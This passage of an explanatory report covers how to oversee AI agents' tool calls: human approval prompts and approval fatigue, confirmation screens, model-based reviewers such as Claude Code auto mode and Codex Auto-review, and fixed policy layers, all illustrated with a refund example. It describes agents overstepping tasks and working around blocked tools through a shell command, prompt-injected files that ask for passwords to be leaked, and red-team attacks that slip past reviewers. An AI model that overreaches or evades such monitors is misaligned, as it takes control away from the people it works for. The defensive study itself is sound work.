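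Sharif's draft gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the EU has since postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly after it. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

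Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification systems. Sharif's compliance checklist presents these requirements as if they applied to high-risk systems in general. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or the source of each argument, so providers have to work out which events are relevant and how much detail to record.

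## Asking the user to confirm each action

The record of the $400 refund listed approval as "None requested". The obvious remedy is for the shop to request approval. The host would pause before running `issue_refund`, show the employee the proposed refund and wait for her to click "Allow" or "Deny".

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while running. They argue that a person must make these decisions, because a user's request is rarely precise and only the user knows what it leaves unsaid. At the support desk, the employee knows that she agreed to $40, so no program has to infer the amount.

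Her knowledge protects the shop only if she uses it when the prompt appears. For an approval to work as a security control, several things have to be true:

- She pays enough attention to notice that something is wrong.
- She understands what the action will do.
- She can refuse, and the refusal holds.
- The screen shows the real action, and the host then runs exactly that action.

### Whether people notice a dangerous action

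Anthropic tested the first condition before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Claude Code prompted them to approve commands as they worked. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's automated check, in which a second model evaluates each call.

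The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed.

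The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

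As with its prompt injection results, Anthropic had a product change to justify. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were safe. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans Claude presents for tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. People evidently read some requests and push back, but a plan is easier to disagree with because the user may prefer another approach.

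According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People did much better in a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which draws on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

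Players of the game missed a third of threats, while testers in Anthropic's study missed 86%. The gap likely has several causes. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas each session in Anthropic's study had only one dangerous prompt. The players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers thought they were there to write code. The game also froze for a couple of seconds after a mistake, so players could learn from it. The time limit probably narrowed the gap by making players miss more. The game and the study also used different dangerous commands, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

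The players' suspicion also led them to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. 45% of the players who saw a routine command that deletes old build files blocked it.

Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for everyday work, because real threats are rare and appear while people are busy with something else. Neither study involved people protecting their own data or their employer's money.

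Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may not be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

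Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and their answers don't show why the difference exists. Still, a company shouldn't expect warnings about the risks to make its staff read every prompt.

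Asking a user to confirm more actions can make a system less safe if her attention runs out. Turan (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing any people. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, and a user who has to approve them all catches 10% of the dangerous ones. If the host asks her only about the 10 that look riskiest, she has time to read them and catches 60% of the dangerous ones among them. Asking less often then stops more dangerous actions, as long as those 10 include more than a sixth of the day's total.

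### Whether people understand what they approve

Even an attentive person needs a prompt that contains the relevant facts. In the browser game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords or keys. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. A log just above the prompt showed the script, but most players apparently didn't read it or didn't see what it meant.

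Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same weakness in real use. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or having flaws that would let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the confirmation prompt was uninformative. Some reports were in both groups.

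Zhong and colleagues say the prompts are uninformative because they show commands rather than their effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. The reports can't show how often prompts prevented harm, because people rarely write a report when no files are lost.

Better confirmation screens appear to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) compared four designs, each tested on 20 volunteers. All 80 volunteers judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe actions were visibly wrong, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient. Others were cumulative violations, which looked harmless unless the reviewer connected them with earlier steps.

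| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

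At the support desk, the first screen might show only that the assistant has proposed a refund. The second would show that the refund is $400 on order 4417. The third would add the employee's request for a $40 refund, but within a list of everything the assistant had read and done. The fourth would put her request next to a sentence saying that this call will pay the customer $400.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of organizing the full log is much less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organizing it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version of the log.

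Even with the best confirmation screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions under favorable conditions. They had nothing else to do, made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, and saw an unsafe action half the time. People who see one unsafe action a month would probably miss more.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered research questions correctly. One display listed the agent's steps. A redesigned display also listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked them to the evidence.

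The redesign helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could be chance in such a small group. When people accepted an incorrect answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The marks may have contributed, because they reflected the agent's own reasoning and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. The participants were checking finished answers, not approving actions, but the facts on an approval screen should likewise come from what the host recorded, not from the agent's account of its work.

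### Making a refusal hold

If the employee notices the $400 and clicks "Deny", the assistant may treat the refusal like any other failed call and try $390 or a different tool. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that, when a policy blocked one tool from reading a file, read it with a shell command instead.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what to permit. The paper recommends that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. The shop could offer a "Deny" button that blocks only this refund and a second button that blocks every refund on the order until the employee enters an amount herself.

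Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An employee who has allowed 50 refunds in a row has not necessarily decided that the assistant should stop asking. If the host turned those approvals into a standing rule, it would give the assistant more authority based on the decisions she paid least attention to.

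### Rules that users set in advance

Users could instead write standing rules before the agent starts. Yan compared this approach with two others in a study of 113 people who don't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

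One group of users approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average total time |
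|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with referral | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they left most decisions to the user. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about (67%). People who were asked to confirm every action approved 40% of the overreach actions.

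Some of that difference is to be expected, because the strictest people chose "never" and left the more permissive ones to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's study can't identify the reason. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

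A "never" rule would sometimes have been the better choice. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so one for that category would have stopped them without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of 35 people chose it. The others didn't know what the agent would do that day, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open, but their rule gave no protection by itself.

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking the user to approve every action. This difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review did not. The four categories were also broad, and the study didn't offer rules such as "ask before spending more than $20", which might have settled more decisions in advance.

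Approving an action outside the agent's task isn't always a mistake, because users are entitled to extend the task. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which it hadn't been told to do but which many travellers would welcome. Yan's figures therefore measure how strictly people held the agent to its original task, not how often they came to harm.

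### Why two studies rank people and automated review differently

Yan's results seem to contradict Anthropic's. In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action blocked slightly more overreach than people who had help from an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

This is because the two automated reviewers had different powers. Anthropic's could block a command, while Yan's could only allow an action or refer it to the user, and it referred all seven overreach actions. People therefore made all the decisions behind both the 53.9% and the 59.6%, so the study didn't test whether a model or a person judges better.

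If Yan's reviewer had blocked every action it referred to a person, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Only one model was tested, on 18 scripted actions, which is too few to estimate its accuracy. But the result fits Anthropic's finding that a model can identify suspicious actions well, and it suggests that much of this benefit may be lost if a person then approves nearly half of them.

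People blocked far more in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, probably for much the same reasons as in the browser game. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, the screens described them in plain language, and the session took only about 11 minutes. An action like publicly posting that the user is travelling is also easier to judge than a shell command.

### Approving exactly what runs

All of these studies assume that the screen accurately describes the pending action. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the description the user sees. If a prompt injection has taken control of the agent, the displayed text can differ from what runs, and even a careful user will approve the wrong action.

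Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity. The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to digital money and show each payment on their own screen before the owner confirms it. An approval has consent integrity if it meets four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description, and bases it on the action itself.
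2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent.
3. The agent can't alter the screen or answer the prompt on the user's behalf.
4. No other action can run under the same approval.

The host can meet the fourth condition by binding each approval to a hash of the action. When the employee approves a $40 refund on order 4417, the host writes out the tool's name and arguments in a standard form and stores their hash with her approval. Just before running the refund, it computes the hash again. If the amount has changed to $400, the hashes differ and the host refuses to run the refund. The shop should also let each approval work only once, because a second identical call would have the same hash and pay the customer twice.

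When an approval is tied to a hash, the hash detects changes only in the data it was computed from. The text `npm run analyze` stays the same when someone changes the script it runs, so an approval of that command has to cover the script's contents as well.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for shell commands, because no program can work out the effect of every command in advance. Weng therefore sets a more modest goal. The trusted program should mark any action it can't explain as "uninspectable" and ask the user about it, and should never present it as safe.

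Weng tested a prototype on two collections of commands written by other people. The first contained 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as uninspectable and let 133 (10.0%) pass without a prompt. The second contained 28,798 examples of normal use, of which the prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable.

Both error rates depend on a list of programs that the prototype trusts. A longer list means fewer needless prompts but more undetected misuse, since an attacker can misuse a trusted program. A shorter list does the reverse, and a user who sees "uninspectable" on most normal commands will soon stop reading the warning. Weng concludes that developers can adjust this tradeoff but can't eliminate it with a program that looks only at the commands.

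The 87.0% figure probably overstates the burden for a typical developer. The examples covered 6,503 tools regardless of how often people use each one, and most developers rely on far fewer. But Weng left the hardest engineering out of the prototype by assuming that every action passes through the trusted program and that the agent can't touch the screen. Weng also did not test whether people understand the descriptions.

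The support desk has a much easier task because `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, so the host can state accurately what the call will do without decoding anything. A company that gives its agent a few narrow tools instead of a general command line can write approval screens that are accurate and easy to read.

### Which confirmations are worth asking for

Developers have alternatives to asking the user to confirm every action. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer review by a model as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control that review. But some actions don't need approval in advance, because the user can undo them.

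Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, on this principle. It keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and requests approval beforehand only for access to sensitive places, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. In 11 further tasks, a routine-looking command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, so the user would have had to spot them in the final review. The test didn't measure whether users would do so.

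The timing of the host's requests also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during long tasks. Checking at selected points during the task took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can stop an error before the agent builds on it. The study covered accidental errors, and a schedule that saves time on those won't necessarily catch an attack.

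Neither holding back changes nor checking later helps with a refund or an email, which the shop can't easily take back. For these, a confirmation is worth asking for if the employee knows something that the host can't check, and if the question comes up rarely enough for her to read it. Applied to the support assistant, that might give the following:

| Proposed call | Should the host ask? | Reason |
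|---|---|---|
| Look up the order on the open ticket | No | It changes nothing, and the employee may already see the record |
| Refund an amount that the employee entered herself | No | She has already decided |
| Refund an amount that the model chose, up to the price paid | Yes | Only she knows what she agreed with the customer |
| Refund more than the customer paid | No, the host should refuse | She has no authority to approve it |
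| Email the address on the order | No | The grant already covers it |
| Email any other address | Yes | It should be rare, and she can check with the customer first |

The median confirmation time for Hossain and colleagues' best screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, 100 confirmations a day would take the employee almost an hour. If she spends much less time than that, she probably isn't reading them. Anthropic, which has the most to gain from replacing manual review, still recommends it for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where a mistake could be expensive enough to justify the time.

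If most refunds end up in the third row of the table, the field for the amount is probably worth adding to the form after all. An employee can click "Allow" without reading the $400 beside it, but to fill in an empty field she has to recall the amount she agreed to.

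## Having a second model review each call

Because people miss so many dangerous actions, some companies have handed most confirmations to a second model. The host pauses before a risky call, as it would for human approval, and a reviewer model decides whether to allow it. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewer did far better than the human testers in Anthropic's study.

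Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and by July every user could turn it on. In August it became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless a setting overrides it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

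### The order of checks

The reviewer handles only some of an agent's calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, and the current documentation describe a fixed sequence:

1. Ordinary code compares the call with rules that the user or company has set. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets it through.
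2. Code also allows most calls that only read files, and most edits inside the project's folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
3. Any other call goes to a fast filter. The reviewer model produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the call, the model receives the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.
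5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result. It also receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there was no user to ask, the March version ended the run, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

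Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were that broad.

A shop could build a similar reviewer for its support assistant. Code would allow `lookup_order` because it only reads data. A $40 refund on order 4417 would go to the filter, which should pass it because the employee's message includes that order and amount. A $400 refund should fail both the filter and the reasoned check, and the assistant would then have to try again or ask the employee.

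### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages, the agent's calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It removes all tool results and everything the agent wrote to explain itself.

The agent's explanations are a risk because they could persuade the reviewer to allow an unsafe action. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, and a reviewer that read this might agree. Tool results are a risk because hostile text usually arrives in them. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The reviewer never receives that instruction, but it can still reject the call because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

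Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it received only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results prevents the reviewer from seeing where many values came from. If an agent proposes to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. Similarly, if the employee at the support desk writes, "Refund what we agreed with the customer," and the agent proposes a $400 refund, the reviewer can't tell whether the amount came from a manager's note, came from the ticket or was made up.

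Anthropic has since given the reviewer back a few facts, which are supplied by code instead of the agent. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work in a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the reviewer. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result, which the shop's host could use to supply the price the customer paid.

The shop would also have to keep the ticket separate from the employee's message. If its software pasted the two together, the reviewer would receive the customer's words as if the employee had written them.

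### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

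| | False positives, real calls | False negatives, real overreach | False negatives, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check cuts needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls. It also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, and it causes more than half of the final misses on the real overreaching actions.

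Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, which is too few for a precise estimate. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The reviewer missed 9 of 52 overreaching actions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 9.4% to 29.7% for its miss rate. It might therefore miss anywhere from one overreaching action in eleven to nearly one in three. The same method gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks.

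These ranges allow only for chance. The collection of 52 included only actions that somebody had noticed, and a model may also find it harder to recognise the overreach that people miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer in March, but Sonnet 5 is now the default, so the current rates may be quite different.

The rarer overreach is, the larger the share of the reviewer's blocks that are mistakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 10,000 calls, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten that overreach and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Anthropic can accept this because the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one retry, whereas a deletion the reviewer misses may be permanent.

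### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the existing history of those changes. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases the user had approved a similar action once, and the reviewer took that as permission for the next one.

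Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no version that gained more than it cost.

Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's message can lift an ordinary block only if it describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" therefore authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too vague. Many requests fall between the two. If the employee tells the support assistant to "sort out the lamp ticket", she might mean a refund, a replacement or just an apology, and a human colleague could easily guess wrong too.

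Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside testing

By August, Anthropic had compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

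Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at that level or above from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rates across all sessions are presumably far lower.

The comparison favors auto mode, but it isn't an experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, and this could explain some of the difference. Anthropic's description also doesn't mention people checking the grades. Still, the result points the same way as the study with paid testers, which controlled what each reviewer was shown.

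Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, tested the reviewer more aggressively. Over two weeks it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

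Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, so Anthropic had evidently done more than patch the examples it was given. The 7% does not indicate the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Auto-review examines only the calls that need approval to go beyond those limits.

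*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent, Codex, found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The two products differ most in what the reviewer receives, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains:

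| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Further checks by the reviewer | None of its own; code supplies a few facts | Can look up missing facts, but rarely does |
| Limit on repeated refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

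With OpenAI's design, a reviewer at the support desk could see that the $400 figure came from the customer's ticket, but it would also have to read any instruction the customer had planted there. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, some attacks succeeded against Auto-review and none against auto mode, but the agents were also different models, so the result doesn't show which design is better.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of boundary-crossing actions that users had approved. The reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, since people approve actions readily. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, but the resulting 9.7% false-negative rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions.

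### Whether a reading of intent can be a security control

A reviewer of this kind fixes part of the problem with relying on tool selection, because the model that proposes a call no longer decides whether it goes ahead. Auto mode also comes closer to meeting Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor than an instruction in a prompt does. Code sends the reviewer every call that the earlier rules haven't settled, and outsiders have less influence over the reviewer because it doesn't receive the tool results. It fails the third requirement because nobody can analyse a large language model completely, and in Baracaldo's terms it is still a soft mechanism.

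Auto mode's rules for the reviewer are written in ordinary language. Some are absolute, such as the rule against leaking data, which no user request can lift. But a model still has to recognise that a call would leak data, and it can get that wrong. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this", and the reviewer will treat them as grounds for blocking. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so a limit disappears if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the sentence that set it. Anthropic tells users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule instead.

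The reason to use a model anyway is that permission often depends on what the user meant. The same force-push command can follow "clean up the repo" or "force-push this branch", and a rule that examines only the command has to allow it in both cases or block it in both. Anthropic's trial of a reviewer that received only the calls had the same problem, and it blocked actions that users had requested. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

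This argument is strongest for open-ended work such as programming, where nobody can list the acceptable actions beforehand. It is weaker for a support desk, where the employee could enter the amount on a form.

The case against a second reviewer is that testing can estimate its average error rate but can't establish a maximum. If an agent proposes ten overreaching actions in a year and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The two ends of the Wilson interval give 63% and 97%. Attackers look for whatever works, as Rehberger did with auto mode, so the average rate doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this type ever to give deterministic guarantees.

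The reviewing model has no guaranteed maximum error rate, which is a reason to restrict what it can approve. It isn't a reason to do without a reviewer, because a tired employee has no guaranteed maximum either. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes such a restriction at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it, and the reviewer judges the rest.

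If the shop's code capped refunds on order 4417 at $60 in total, the reviewer would only have to judge whether a refund within that limit matches the employee's request for $40. Its worst mistake on the lamp would then cost the shop $20.

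## Fixed rules checked outside the model

A policy layer is code outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates tool calls by fixed rules, such as a $60 cap on refunds for order 4417. It doesn't consult a model when making decisions, so a cleverly worded ticket can't override its rules. But it can only apply the rules it has been given to the facts it receives.

### From a proposed call to a decision

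The layer sits between the model's output and the tool. It can run inside the host, in a small proxy on the same machine or in a central gateway that serves many agents. Mellafe Zuvic considers all three equally secure as long as every call with side effects passes through the layer. If the shop also gave its assistant a command line that could read a file containing the refund service's password, the assistant could issue refunds without going through the layer. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, avoid this by keeping the credential behind the layer, where the agent can't reach it.

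A full policy layer acts at two checkpoints, once when the host lists the tools and again when the model proposes a call:

1. The host requests the list of tools. The layer removes the ones this agent may not use, and the model receives the rest.
2. The model proposes a call. The layer receives the tool's name and argument values, along with facts from sources the model can't write to, such as which ticket is open and what the customer paid.
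3. The layer finds the rules for that tool and compares the values with them. If no rule allows the call, the layer denies it.
4. If the layer allows the call, the host runs it. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the layer returns an error to the model, asks a person or ends the task.
5. The layer records the call, the rule and the decision.

Removing forbidden tools from the list reduced forbidden choices to 0% in Uppala's test. The layer still has to check each call the model makes, because a model can guess a removed tool's name or copy it from an attacker's text, and the tool may still work.

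An error message that explains why a call was denied helps the model find an acceptable way to finish the task, but it also shows an attacker what to try next. Millstone and colleagues' layer returns only a failure, with no reason. At the support desk, a message that the limit is $60 could lead the assistant to request $60, which the layer would allow. After a denied refund, the host should probably hand the matter to the employee.

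### Three calls through the refund rules

The shop's rules for refunds could look like this:

```
decide(call, ticket):
    if call.tool is "issue_refund":
        order = find_order(call.order_id)

        R1 = order exists and order.customer is ticket.customer
        R2 = call.amount is a finite number, above 0 and at most order.total
        R3 = no refund on this order is complete or in progress

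        if R1 and R2 and R3:
            allow

    deny
```

The last line also covers tools that have no rule, and rules for `lookup_order` and `send_email` would go above it. The host should treat any error in this code as a denial.

Suppose that order 4417 is the $60 lamp, that order 5120 is another customer's $85 purchase, and that neither has had a refund.

| Proposed call | R1: this customer's order | R2: within the order total | R3: no earlier refund | Decision |
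|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund("4417", 40)` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| `issue_refund("4417", 400)` | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| `issue_refund("5120", 40)` | No | Yes | Yes | Deny |

R3 is hard to enforce when two calls arrive together, because both could pass the check before either refund is complete. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking a limit and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that the second check takes the first refund into account. If the refund service then fails to reply, the shop should keep the reservation until it knows whether the payment went through. R3 will also block some legitimate refunds, such as a second partial refund when another part of the lamp turns out to be broken.

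For the $400 call, the log would contain the arguments, the order total of $60, the version of the rules, the failed rule R2 and the decision to deny. An auditor can run the same code on the same facts and get the same decision. She can also work out what the code would decide for a call that nobody has made yet.

The log still doesn't show why the model wrote 400, but R2 gives the same result whatever the reason. Similarly, if the rules allow the assistant to refund $60, the log proves that the amount was within the rules but not that anyone agreed to it.

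### What common toolkits leave out

Developers who build agents with popular toolkits usually have to add this check themselves. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public code to see what happens between a model requesting a tool call and the tool running.

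LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, check the form of the input and run the tool. A developer can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values can't block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available operations and use a key with limited permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and currency the model chose.

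All three let developers add a stricter check or human approval, so the audit found a safeguard that is missing by default, not a flaw that lets outsiders break in. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

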